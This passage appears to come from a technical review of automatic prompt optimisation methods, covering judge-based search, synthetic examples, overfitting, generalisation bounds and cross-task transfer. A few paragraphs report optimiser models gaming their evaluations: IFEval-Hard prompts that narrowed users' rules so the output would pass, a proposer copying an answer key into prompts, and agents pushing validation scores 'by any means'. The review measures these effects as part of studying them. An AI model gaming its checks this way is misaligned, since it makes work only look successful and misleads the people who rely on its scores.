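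Xiang and colleagues tested SPO on five benchmarks, using GPT-4o-mini as the target and judge and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the proposer. SPO averaged about 67, compared with 66.6 for OPRO, 64.8 for APE and 63.9 for TextGrad, all of which used correct answers. A plain step-by-step prompt averaged 63.8. The differences between SPO and the best of the other searches are too small to matter, but SPO cost about $0.15 per dataset, while the others cost between $2.71 and $13.14.

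On Navigate, accuracy rose as the first few questions were added, then levelled off or fell. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a search with too few questions overfits to them, while too many make the input so long that the judge performs worse.

The choice of judge may matter a lot. On Navigate, with Claude 3 Haiku as the target, SPO scored 82.0 when the judge was either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3 70B, but only 68.2 when it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is generally a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. Some of that gap could be chance, because the paper reports both 82.0 and 89.7 for what appears to be the same combination of models.

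A more basic problem is that the search optimises for the judge's preferences. If the judge tends to pick long, confident answers, prompts that produce them will keep being selected. Random ordering doesn't correct this bias. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains, but argue that it doesn't affect the overall direction of the search, since each verdict is only a reference for the next round. That seems too optimistic, because the verdict decides which prompt survives, and a consistent bias would push every round in the same direction.

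Benchmarks with known answers can reveal such a bias, but open-ended tasks have no independent check. SPO also improved prompts for writing, role play and humanities questions, and small models with its prompts often beat larger models without them. However, GPT-4o judged those comparisons and GPT-4o-mini had judged the search, and two models from the same family may well have similar biases.

### PrefPO, with and without labels

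*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) compares a judge that knows the correct answers with one that doesn't. In each of 15 rounds, the program draws two prompts at random from a pool and runs both on the training examples. The judge reads the outputs and a description of what counts as good, picks the better set and explains what was wrong with the other. It doesn't see the prompts, so it can't favor one for sounding sensible. The proposer then rewrites the losing prompt and adds the new version to the pool.

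The experiments used GPT-4o as the target, GPT-5 as both judge and proposer, and nine tasks from BIG-Bench Hard with 50 training examples each. In the labelled version, the judge received the correct answer with each output. The unlabelled version left out the correct answers during the rewriting, but the program still appears to have picked the final prompt using a labelled validation set of up to 100 questions.

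PrefPO averaged 87.5% with labels, about the same as MIPROv2 (87.3%) and GEPA (87.0%) and ahead of TextGrad (85.0%). It averaged 83.9% without labels, only one point above an existing prompt with three worked examples (82.9%).

Almost all of the loss came from three tasks. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 77.4% on recommending films, from 91.5% to 80.7% on recognising shapes from drawing commands, and from 81.8% to 67.7% on deciding whom a pronoun refers to. On the other six tasks, the two versions were within 1.5 points of each other. Even with labels, PrefPO scored almost ten points below MIPROv2 on film recommendations.

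The pronoun task shows what goes wrong. Singhal and colleagues measured how often the judge picked the better prompt (counting ties as correct) and how often a rewritten prompt beat the one it came from.

| Training examples | Judge right, with labels | Judge right, without | Rewrite better, with labels | Rewrite better, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 54% | 57% | 41% |
| 15 | 76% | 49% | 64% | 41% |
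| 30 | 89% | 42% | 87% | 39% |
| 50 | 90% | 45% | 89% | 40% |

Without labels, the judge did no better than chance, and more examples didn't help. The average rewrite lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The unlabelled search still finished well above the 54.8% that GPT-4o scored with a basic prompt. That gain probably came from the starting pool, which included a prompt to think step by step, and from the labelled validation set.

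The method did much better where the requirements could be stated in full. IFEval-Hard contains 148 requests with checkable rules, such as a minimum number of sentences, that GPT-4o had broken at least once in 20 attempts. On these requests, the judge picked the better prompt 82% of the time, and rewrites raised the pass rate by an average of 13.6 points. PrefPO's final prompts passed all 20 runs on 82.4% of the requests, compared with 84.5% for TextGrad, a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison left out GEPA and MIPROv2 because they look for one prompt to cover many inputs, and this task needed a separate prompt for each request.

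The shop's task is a mixture of the two. A judge can recognize "I want my money back" as a request for a refund. But the right label for "I opened the box but never used the pan. Can I send it back?" depends on what the shop wants, which the judge can't determine unless the description covers returns. Somebody has to think of such rules, although writing them down may take less work than labelling hundreds of messages.

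A search can also exploit clear criteria. On IFEval-Hard, some prompts made the rules stricter to increase the chance of passing, for example by asking for exactly 65 sentences when the user had wanted at least 50. The output passes, but the prompt rules out other answers the user would have accepted. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking. A separate judge found it in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. The judge also flagged 13% of the original requests, which no search had changed, so these rates are only approximate.

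With a limited budget, a better proposer improved results more than a better judge. With GPT-4o in both roles, 68.2% of the requests passed all 20 runs. Replacing only the judge with GPT-5 raised this to 74.3%, and replacing only the proposer raised it to 79.7%.

### Asking people which output is better

People can make the same comparisons, which avoids substituting a model's preferences for the user's. The difficulty is the number of comparisons. Fifty prompts make 1,225 pairs, and a fair test of each pair needs several inputs.

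*Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) reduces the work by assuming that every prompt $p$ has a hidden score $u(p)$. A common model of such choices gives the probability that a person prefers the output of prompt $a$ to that of prompt $b$ as

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(a)-u(b))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one unit raises it to 73%. A small neural network learns to predict the scores from past choices, so the program can estimate how two prompts would compare without testing that pair. The program then chooses which two to show next. The paper applied the method to instructions for language models, prompts for image generators and the choice among finished responses.

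Having people click on the better of two outputs only selects from prompts that already exist. The click doesn't record what was wrong with the other output, so somebody would have to add an explanation for the proposer.

The same mathematics works with a judge model. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) treats the search as a dueling bandit, a version of the slot-machine problem in which the gambler learns only which of two machines did better. With a fixed number of comparisons, it beat other label-free methods on BIG-Bench Hard and on MS MARCO, a set of questions from web searches. One variant of PrefPO rates prompts with Elo, the chess rating system, which uses the same formula on a different scale. This variant always compared the two highest-rated prompts and did no better than random draws (81.1% against 82.4% on IFEval-Hard), probably because one verdict gives too little information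 about a prompt.

People also disagree. When Singhal and colleagues asked 16 researchers and engineers to rate the clarity of prompts, agreement among the raters was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on outputs could be higher, but a few clicks from one employee would be an unreliable basis for choosing a prompt.

Comparisons make little sense for sorting refund requests, because an employee who reads a message can label it just as quickly, and that label can be used to score every later prompt. Comparisons are more useful when the model writes replies to customers, because there is no single right answer to record.

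### Writing examples that expose weaknesses

Another option is to have a model invent the labelled examples. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SIPDO*, generate them one at a time and make each harder than the last:

1. The program fixes the answer first, for example "no". A generator model sees a couple of real examples and writes a new question to fit that answer at the current level of difficulty.
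2. On difficult subjects, three models check the question and answer, and the program discards any example that they don't all approve.
3. The target model answers the question under the current prompt.
4. If the answer is wrong, a model analyses the error, suggests a change and edits the prompt. This repeats until the prompt handles the failed example.
5. The program tests the edited prompt on all earlier synthetic examples. Any new failure goes back for repair.
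6. Once the prompt passes, the generator moves on to a harder example. Most searches had ten levels.

For the shop, an easy message whose correct label is "no" might be "When do you open on Sunday?" A harder one might be "My sister got her money back for this pan. Do you have it in blue?" A prompt that leads the model to answer "yes" whenever a message contains "money back" would fail on the harder one, which would give the proposer an error to fix.

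On six BIG-Bench tasks with GPT-4o, SIPDO averaged 89.1%. PromptAgent, a search that learns from errors on real labelled examples, averaged 89.2%, APE 82.4% and a step-by-step prompt 81.5%. With GPT-4o-mini, SIPDO averaged 87.3% and PromptAgent 85.2%. On three sets of logic problems, GPT-4o averaged 86.4% with SIPDO and 80.2% with a step-by-step prompt.

The rising difficulty was essential. When Yu and colleagues removed it, GPT-4o's average on the BIG-Bench tasks fell from 89.1% to 73.7%, lower than with the plain step-by-step prompt, and its score on object counting fell from 91.1% to 53.8%. The generator's examples became shorter and easier, so a prompt could pass all of them and still do badly on the real task. Asking directly for the most unusual examples didn't help, because the examples were either easy enough for the target to solve at once or small variations on ordinary cases.

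Invented examples can also have wrong answers. Choosing the answer first reduces the risk, but the generator may still write a question that doesn't fit it. For the geometry task, Yu and colleagues needed templates and a program that worked out each shape from its drawing commands. If the three checkers make the same mistakes as the generator, their approval is weak evidence that an answer is right.

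Yu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on a prompt's error rate on the hardest examples the generator could produce. The proof assumes that every synthetic label is correct. The limit depends on the prompt's errors on real labelled data, so it offers little reassurance to someone who has no such data.

The method can't supply knowledge that the generator lacks. Real messages are valuable because they contain problems that nobody thought to invent. For example, if the shop's customers ask for refunds in an unusual way that neither the generator nor the couple of real examples reflects, the search will never test for it.

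### Putting the labels in the prompt

The shop can also put labeled examples it already has into the prompt as demonstrations, as CAPO and MIPROv2 do. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, compared this approach with searching for better instructions. They set aside a fifth of each BIG-Bench Hard task, about 50 questions, for the search. The target model was PaLM 2. As in MIPRO, the demonstrations were the model's own correct worked answers, so they needed no extra labels.

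The table gives average test accuracy. The seed instruction was "Let's think step by step", and ProTeGi found the best of the searched instructions.

| Instruction | No demonstrations | Three at random | Three chosen by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.3 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| ProTeGi's | 68.1 | 70.8 | 77.3 |

Wan and colleagues found that three demonstrations chosen by a very simple search, paired with an unoptimized instruction, beat the best searched instruction by almost five points. The search started with random sets of three and repeatedly swapped one demonstration in the best set. Combining it with instruction search worked best, even when the two searches split the same total number of prompt evaluations.

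Demonstrations seem to work because the model copies their method. On a task about dancers who keep swapping partners, accuracy rose from 38% to 86% with a demonstration that listed each dancer's partner after every swap. On recognising sarcasm, where step-by-step reasoning doesn't help, the best demonstrations gave the answer immediately, and the model did the same even though the prompt told it to work step by step.

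Some instructions found by search accidentally included demonstrations. One of ProTeGi's prompts, for putting adjectives in the right order, contained examples that the proposer had copied from its error reports. The full prompt scored 84.5%, the copied examples alone 80.5%, and the prompt without them 71.0%.

The advantage was already smaller on a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, where the seed scored 75.1%, ProTeGi's instructions 80.4%, searched demonstrations 82.4% and both together 84.5%. A year later, Agrawal and colleagues found the opposite order. GEPA's instructions beat MIPROv2's combination of instructions and demonstrations on all six of their benchmarks. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of demonstrations, because GEPA also has a better way of writing instructions. When Singhal and colleagues ran the same two methods on BIG-Bench Hard, the methods scored about the same.

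Demonstrations help recent models less on maths. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that even high-quality worked solutions gave strong models little or no improvement over a plain instruction on GSM8K and MATH, presumably because the models can already lay out a solution without examples. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) describes cases in which correct demonstrations made a model less accurate than it was with none. The gains from demonstrations in the cross-domain evaluation came with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, so they may not carry over to current models.

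The shop could try its labels both ways and compare the results on the same validation messages. It may not have to keep the demonstrations, which add to the cost of every query. On the pronoun task, PrefPO did best with 50 training examples when it started from prompts that contained demonstrations. The final prompts often had none, because the proposer had turned them into instructions.

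## Whether the gain holds on new examples of the same task

A fresh test split shows how well the kitchenware shop's prompt will sort new mail that resembles the old. After Christmas, though, customers may start writing about five items at once, or asking for a refund on a gift someone else bought. The task is still the same, but a prompt that handles ordinary messages may fail on these, and a test split of old mail can't show that.

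### Validation gains and test gains

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) ran 19 short searches on five benchmarks, with GPT-5 as the proposer and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1 Mini as the target. Two searches kept the seed prompt because it already did very well. The other 17 returned edited prompts, which gained an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation split and 5.2 on the test split. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of those 17, but in three of the 12, test accuracy fell, each time by a single answer.

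Gains are normally somewhat smaller on test examples than on validation examples. About half of the searches returned the prompt with the best validation score, which introduces selection bias, and from the second round GPT-5 could also read validation examples whose results had changed. The gain fell only from 2.9 points on validation to 2.6 on test for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, but from 15.0 to 8.9 for the other benchmarks. For six of the ten edited MMLU prompts, the search simply returned the last prompt written, which leaves less room for selection bias.

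Using the test examples as feedback during the search has a far larger effect. Mitra and Mahmud tested this with an earlier version of their method on hearsay, a US legal rule about using statements made outside court as evidence. The search raised accuracy on 64 test questions from 68.8% to 73.4% when GPT-5 wasn't given them, and to 95.3% when GPT-5 received them as feedback.

A large validation gain can also become a loss on new examples. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* tested SkillOpt on HotpotQA with Qwen3.8-27B as the target model. SkillOpt edits a page of advice placed before the task. The one edit it accepted raised F1 from 62.0 to 77.6 on the examples used for selection, but F1 on 500 new questions fell by 3.2 points. With the same target model, however, GEPA's prompt for maths problems raised accuracy on 250 new problems from 82.8% to 90.4%.

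Small validation sets can hide differences between prompts as well as exaggerate them. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts for checking whether a source supports a claim both got 16 of 24 examples right. On 120 new examples, one set got ten more right than the other.

### Newly right and newly wrong answers

Average accuracy shows only the balance between the answers that a new prompt fixes and the ones it spoils. Mitra and Mahmud counted both:

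| Benchmark | Target model | Test examples | Newly right | Newly wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (PUPA) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Exact instructions (IFBench) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | -1 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 |

The counts help distinguish a real gain from luck. If a new prompt were no better than the old one, each changed answer would be equally likely to become right or wrong. Ten changes would then all be improvements about once in a thousand tries, while a split at least as favourable as 31 to 23 would occur about one time in six. Over all the searches, 101 test answers became right and 59 became wrong, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The searches helped on average, but they spoiled about three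 answers for every five they fixed.

These changes matter to anyone who already relies on the old prompt. The two hearsay prompts barely affected accuracy, but they changed the result on 27% and 35% of the test questions. Little of this is random variation in the target model's output. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on IFBench, one of 42 results changed, compared with ten for an edited prompt.

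For the hearsay task, GPT-5 replaced the seed prompt's one-sentence instruction with a six-step procedure. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the validation score rose from 19 to 24 out of 25, but the test score rose only from 35 to 36 out of 49. Reading the new prompt wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the procedure looks like sensible legal guidance.

Mitra and Mahmud also tested whether it helps to tell GPT-5 which answers its last edit had fixed or broken. They ran five hearsay searches with this report and five without it, all continuing from the same first-round prompt. With the report, fewer training answers changed per round (3.1 versus 5.2). Test accuracy still fell by more than five points on average in both groups, although validation accuracy rose.

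### A research agent on new topics

Random test splits can still contain near-copies of the training examples. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using different topics for training and testing. Its system answers questions from a fixed collection of news articles. One model plans the report, and another searches the articles and gathers citations. GEPA rewrote the system prompts of both. A report with a wrong answer scored 0, and a correct one scored up to 1, depending mostly on whether its links worked and whether judge models rated the cited pages as relevant and as supporting the report.

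The search used 24 training questions and 24 validation questions, and the test split had 500 questions on 254 other topics. The best prompts raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874 and the test score from 0.702 to 0.781. The test gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107) was real but well under half the validation gain of 0.202. Scores improved on 287 test questions and fell on 147. Prompts from two repeat searches raised the test score by 0.130 and 0.112.

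The proposer, GPT-5.5, had copied training questions and their answers into the winning prompts, and this answer key took up 52% of one prompt and 39% of the other. The key didn't raise scores. The new prompts gained 0.090 on the exact training questions, about the same as on new topics. On fresh questions about the training articles, they gained 0.071 where the key covered the article and 0.154 where it didn't. The key is therefore an unlikely cause of the shortfall, especially since the validation questions were about different articles.

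Lumer and colleagues instead blame the small sample and noisy judge used to select prompts. A rough calculation supports them. In their test results, the change in score had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across questions, which gives a standard error of 0.065 on 24 questions. If six new prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, the best-scoring one would look about 0.08 better than it was. The actual overestimate was 0.123, and it ranged from 0.034 to 0.160 across the three searches.

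The small sample probably matters more than the noisy judge. In a separate experiment, the gap between validation and test gains was 0.049 when every answer was scored three times, compared with 0.043 when it was scored once. Each figure averages only two searches, so this is weak evidence. The kind of feedback had a clearer effect in the same experiment. When the proposer received a single total score instead of comments on each aspect of the citations, its prompts did slightly worse than the seed on new topics (-0.021, compared with +0.075 with the comments).

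Lumer and colleagues also removed the answer key from the winning prompts, leaving general rules such as putting the answer first and attaching one claim to each citation. On 100 test questions, the seed prompt scored 0.684, the shortened version 0.731 and the full version 0.767. The difference between the shortened and full versions is within the noise, so the general rules account for at least much of the gain. The test is too small to prove that the answer key was useless.

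### A guarantee for fixed candidates

Test results show how much particular gains shrank. A generalisation bound limits in advance how far a score can be above the true accuracy. For one prompt chosen before anyone looks at the examples, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of its score on $n$ examples being at least $\varepsilon$ too high is no more than $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $m$ such prompts, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most $m$ times as large. Setting $m e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to a small probability $d$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

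$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/d)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-d$, no candidate's true accuracy is more than $\varepsilon$ below its score. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives a version that covers errors in both directions.

For fifty prompts, 100 messages and $d = 0.05$, the margin is 18.6 percentage points. If the winning prompt scores 80%, its true accuracy is therefore at least 61.4%, with 95% confidence. This bound is very cautious, since luck would typically inflate the winner's score by about ten points even if all fifty prompts were equally good. Doubling the number of prompts widens the margin by only a point, but narrowing it to five points would take about 1,400 messages.

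### Why adaptive search breaks the assumption

The bound holds only if the candidates don't depend on the examples used to score them. Automatic Prompt Engineer meets this condition if it writes all its candidates from training examples and scores them on separate ones. A search that runs for several rounds usually doesn't, because later candidates depend on the evaluation set, as Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. At the extreme, the proposer could write a prompt that lists all 100 messages with their answers, which would score 100% but wouldn't help with new mail. The dependence is much weaker in GEPA, where the proposer reads only training examples, but GEPA still uses validation scores to choose which prompts to revise.

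*The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) deliberately produced this kind of overfitting using a task with made-up labels. Prompts that reused more of the validation examples scored higher on those examples but did badly on new ones. On an easier task, every prompt gave correct answers on all the validation and new examples, so there was no overfitting.

One remedy is to give the search less feedback. Bertran and colleagues return a single bit after each attempt, indicating whether it beat the best score so far. This limits the number of ways the search can unfold, so the bound can cover all of them. For the seventh improvement in a run of 50 attempts, there are about 14 million possible histories. The margin is 4.7 points with 5,000 examples, and by the same formula it would be 33 points with the shop's 100 messages.

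Sun and colleagues seek a stronger guarantee, that every accepted change is a real improvement. In their experiments, a language model repeatedly revised software for classifying land cover, using at least 2,000 evaluation examples. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under other rules were false improvements. Their rule accepted no false improvements, and the software's final accuracy was within 0.04 points of that reached under the best alternative rule.

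This strictness would stop most searches on a small dataset. If the shop tests four prompts per round on 100 messages and has already accepted two changes, a new prompt in the tenth round would have to fix at least 26 wrong answers without spoiling any right ones to be accepted at the 95% level. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) takes a similar approach for coding agents and calculates how many validation examples a chosen guarantee needs.

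Ordinary searches often overfit much less than these worst cases allow. Bertran and colleagues think this is because successful solutions are simple. They had an agent develop machine-learning models using validation scores, then described its approach to a new agent in as few as 32 tokens. The second agent largely matched the first without access to the validation data, so the winning approach can't have depended on many details of that data. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Prompts may behave similarly, since a short prompt can state a general rule but can't hold the answers to many examples.

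### Tighter bounds from informative priors

The bound can also cover adaptive search if $m$ counts every prompt the search could produce. But there are about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens, so the margin on 100 examples is 105 points and the bound guarantees nothing.

The problem is that this count treats gibberish and sensible instructions alike. A prior $P$ assigns each prompt a probability before the search sees the scoring examples, so plausible prompts can have a smaller margin. In a simple version, the margin for prompt $p$ is

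$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(p)) + \ln(1/d)}{2n}}$$

A language model can supply $P$, because it assigns a probability to any text. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) applies this idea in a more elaborate form called a PAC-Bayes bound. Earlier work used the probability of the prompt with no text before it. Madras and colleagues first told the model that a prompt for detecting hate speech would follow, which made "Does this input contain hate speech?" about 300,000 times more probable. They also tried an introduction optimised on prompts from an earlier search.

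Madras and colleagues then used ProTeGi, with 150 to 300 examples, to search for the prompt with the lowest guaranteed upper limit on its error rate. With the informative introduction, the search found "Is this hate speech?", which had a limit of 46.8%. Without an introduction, the best limit was 88.2%. The measured error of "Is this hate speech?" on test examples was only 11.2%, so the guarantee is still far too loose to be useful, as they acknowledge.

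The search for accuracy alone produced a long question about hatred towards groups defined by race, religion and other characteristics, "with the intent to cause harm or marginalize". That prompt's error rate rose from 8.7% in the search to 14.1% on test examples, while the error rate of "Is this hate speech?" fell from 13.1% to 11.2%. The confidence intervals for the test figures overlap, but overfitting would produce this pattern if longer, more specific prompts are more prone to it.

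### Prompt growth and harder versions of a task

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TextReg* that prompts overfit by collecting narrow rules, because each round of the search adds a fix for a few failures. In an object-counting task, a broad rule would be to list every item before giving the total, and a narrow one would be to count tomatoes as vegetables. Narrow rules may do little harm on examples like those in the search, but they lengthen the prompt and can distract the target model when the inputs change.

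Fu and colleagues define a prompt's inefficiency as

$$I(p) = L(p)\,\big(1 - \bar{s}(p)\big)$$

where $L(p)$ is its length in tokens and $\bar{s}(p)$ is how relevant its rules are to a typical input, on average, from 0 to 1. A 200-token prompt scores 20 if its average relevance is 0.9 and 140 if it is 0.3. Nobody can measure relevance exactly, so their method, TextReg, relies on a language model's judgement to keep inefficiency down:

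1. A model checks each proposed correction and discards it if it fits only the example that prompted it or changes only the style. The program keeps a list of accepted rules, and a correction that keeps recurring is more likely to pass.
2. The program compares each new prompt with the previous one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, a model suggests how to shorten it. If the rules seem to have become narrower, the model suggests how to broaden them.
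3. The proposer combines these suggestions with the next correction. If they conflict, the correction takes priority.

Fu and colleagues tested this by searching for prompts on puzzles with three objects and trying them on puzzles with five or seven. Some puzzles involved logical deduction (working out an order from clues), and others involved tracking (following objects through a series of swaps). GPT-4o proposed the prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B was the target during the search. The table shows accuracy on the harder puzzles, averaged over four other small models.

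| Prompt | Deduction, 5 objects | Deduction, 7 objects | Tracking, 5 objects | Tracking, 7 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no search | 55.2 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 52.0 |
| TextGrad | 49.8 | 46.1 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| TextGrad with a length penalty | 54.8 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| TextGrad with as many proposer calls as TextReg | 54.9 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| TextReg | 56.9 | 51.5 | 68.4 | 64.1 |

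On deduction, standard TextGrad did worse than a plain step-by-step prompt. TextReg did best in every column, but about two thirds of its average lead over TextGrad disappeared when TextGrad could make as many calls to the proposer as TextReg. The length penalty helped less, so keeping prompts short isn't enough by itself.

Fu and colleagues also tracked the prompts during the search, using two of the models. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351 over 12 steps, while accuracy on puzzles with seven objects fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts reached 160 tokens, and their accuracy reached 47.0%.

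The finished prompts were tested on different models as well as harder puzzles, so these results mix the effects of both changes. When Llama-3-8B was the target in both the search and the test, TextReg led TextGrad by 3.2 points on tracking seven objects. With prompts found using Qwen, the lead on Llama-3-8B was 10.3 points. Much of TextReg's benefit may therefore come from how well its prompts transfer to a new model. Its leads were also small on a stronger model, Qwen2.5-32B, ranging from 1.0 to 2.2 points.

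Removing narrow rules can slightly lower accuracy when the inputs don't change. On new puzzles with three objects, TextReg scored 91.5% on deduction and 86.0% on tracking, compared with 92.2% and 89.8% for TextGrad. TextReg also doesn't always beat the original prompt. After a search on GSM8K, its prompts averaged 87.0% and 95.7% on two other sets of school maths problems, compared with 87.4% and 95.6% for the plain step-by-step prompt.

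## Whether a prompt found on some tasks helps on others

Transfer is the effect of a prompt on a task it was not searched for, and negative transfer means that the prompt makes the model do worse on that task. Besides sorting refund requests, the kitchenware shop might want its model to decide which department should handle a message. Prompt C would be useless for this second job because it ends with "Otherwise answer no", and the answer has to be a department. An instruction to read the whole message before answering might help with both jobs.

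Some experiments on transfer take a prompt tuned to one task and try it on another. Any benefit on the second task is accidental, because the search did not select for generality. Other experiments search for a single system prompt by scoring every candidate on many tasks, then test the best one on tasks that the search never used.

### How to read a transfer table

A transfer table has a row for each source task, on which the search took place, and a column for each target task, on which researchers test the finished prompt. If $S_{ij}$ is the score on target $j$ with the prompt found on source $i$, and $S_{0j}$ is the score on that target with the seed prompt, the gain from transfer is

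$$G_{ij} = S_{ij} - S_{0j}$$

Cells on the diagonal, where source and target are the same, show the ordinary gain from a search. A negative gain in any other cell is negative transfer.

*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) gives such a table for four benchmarks. The target model was Qwen3-8B, and the search used a version of GEPA in which a judge model helped decide which rewrites to accept.

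| Prompt found on | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.3 | 81.1 | 10.0 | 46.6 |
| IFBench | 6.4 | 86.7 | 12.0 | 52.5 |
| HoVer | 4.4 | 76.7 | 64.0 | 52.7 |
| PUPA | 3.4 | 63.9 | 0.0 | 70.4 |
| The target itself, using ordinary scores | 77.0 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 62.1 |

In each column, the prompt found on that task did best. On HotpotQA and HoVer, prompts found on other tasks produced almost no correct answers. Scores are comparable only within a column. For example, the HoVer prompt (third row) scored higher on IFBench than on HoVer, which the paper attributes to IFBench's lenient scoring.

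The table has no row for the seed prompt, so it doesn't show how the borrowed prompts affected scores. They probably did severe harm on HotpotQA, because the same model scored 42 with the seed prompt in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, although the two set-ups differ. On PUPA, they could have helped, harmed or made no difference.

Part of the drop may also come from the way the paper joined a system's several prompts into one long system prompt to test them on another task. The model may therefore have received instructions to write a search query when it should have given an answer. The test splits had only 30 or 50 examples, which is enough to distinguish 80.3 from 6.4 but not 86.7 from 81.1.

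### Five tasks in one game

Transfer should be easier between tasks that have more in common. Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, used five tasks from BabyAI, a game in which a model moves around a small grid by giving text commands:

- GoTo: reach a named object.
- PickUp: pick up a named object.
- Open: open a door, which may first require finding the right key.
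- PickUp→GoTo: pick up one object, then go to another.
- PutNext: carry one object to another and put it down beside it.

The target model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, used one prompt to describe what it could see and another to choose an action. After a batch of games, the proposer looked for the causes of failures and rewrote one of the two prompts. The program kept a rewrite only if it increased the number of wins by a set margin. Each final test covered 120 games.

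The search on PutNext produced by far the largest gain. The table compares the prompt it found with the hand-written seed prompt on three of the tasks, showing the percentage of games won with each.

| Prompt | PickUp | Open | PutNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 96 | 54 | 8 |
| Found on PutNext | 91 | 65 | 77 |

Prompts found on other tasks failed to transfer to PutNext, where their win rates were at most 15%. In general, prompts from the two most complex tasks, PutNext and PickUp→GoTo, did best on the other tasks, while prompts found on Open helped little elsewhere.

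Fernandes and colleagues attribute this pattern to the skills the tasks share. Every task involves getting to an object, and both PickUp→GoTo and PutNext also involve picking one up. A search on PutNext therefore encounters failures in navigation and in coordinating several steps, and the rules that fix them apply elsewhere. A search on GoTo never produces a game in which the model drops an object in the wrong place, so the proposer has no such failure to base a rule on. Only Open requires working with doors and keys.

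The comparison with the seed prompt makes this explanation less convincing. The PutNext prompt did slightly worse than the seed on PickUp, so its 91% there is not a gain. The seed prompt also stated how to complete all five tasks, so a high score on another task may only mean that the search left those instructions alone. On Open, the PutNext prompt's win rate was 11 percentage points higher than the seed's and about the same as that of prompts found on Open itself, which reached 60% to 62.5% in comparable searches. Even so, the paper concludes that no prompt found on another task improved Open substantially. With 120 games per prompt, the standard error of the difference is about six points, so the gain could be partly luck. It is much clearer that prompts found on simpler tasks did not help with PutNext, because the gap between 15% and 77% is too large for chance.

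All five tasks take place in one game, with the same commands and the same way of seeing the grid. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) runs a related test in chess, taking prompts from puzzles and using them in play against an opponent.

### One system prompt for 42 benchmarks

A search can also reward generality directly. Zhang, Ergen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRIG*, looked for a single system prompt that would raise a model's average score on 42 benchmarks, covering areas such as maths, reasoning, common sense and social understanding. Their method assembles prompts from ready-made components, most of them one sentence long:

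1. The researchers collected 300 system prompts from earlier work and sorted them into nine categories, including roles, emotions, styles and step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o then wrote more, for a total of 9,000 components.
2. They scored 10,000 random combinations and trained a small language model to predict which of two prompts would do better. This model is the ranker.
3. In each round, the ranker discards the worse half of the prompts. The program then makes new prompts from the top tenth by adding, rephrasing, swapping, deleting or merging components, or by mixing two prompts.
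4. The target model answers questions from all 42 benchmarks under 100 of the resulting prompts, and the program uses those scores to retrain the ranker.
5. After 25 rounds, the program returns the prompt with the highest validation accuracy.

The ranker saves rollouts, since testing each of the population's 9,000 prompts on 42 benchmarks would take far too many. Its rankings of unseen prompts correlated at 0.59 with their real order, which is too weak to pick the best prompt but good enough to discard poor ones.

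Zhang and colleagues ran the search on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The winning prompts improved the average score by about 10% over a blank system prompt and did clearly better than "Let's think step by step". ProTeGi, which found a separate task prompt for every benchmark, scored only slightly higher than the winning prompts. The best results came from finding the system prompt first and then searching for task prompts to go with it. The two kinds of prompt fixed different errors. Only one of them gave the right answer on 28% of questions, while both were right on 54% and both were wrong on 18%.

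The search favoured sentences about how to work on a problem. Winning prompts usually contained several, such as instructions to reason step by step (much like the phrase that Automatic Prompt Engineer refined) or to rephrase the question before answering it. They also had about one sentence describing a good quality, such as diligence. Sentences that assign a role, such as "you are an AI assistant", survived the search less often than chance would predict, although companies often recommend them.

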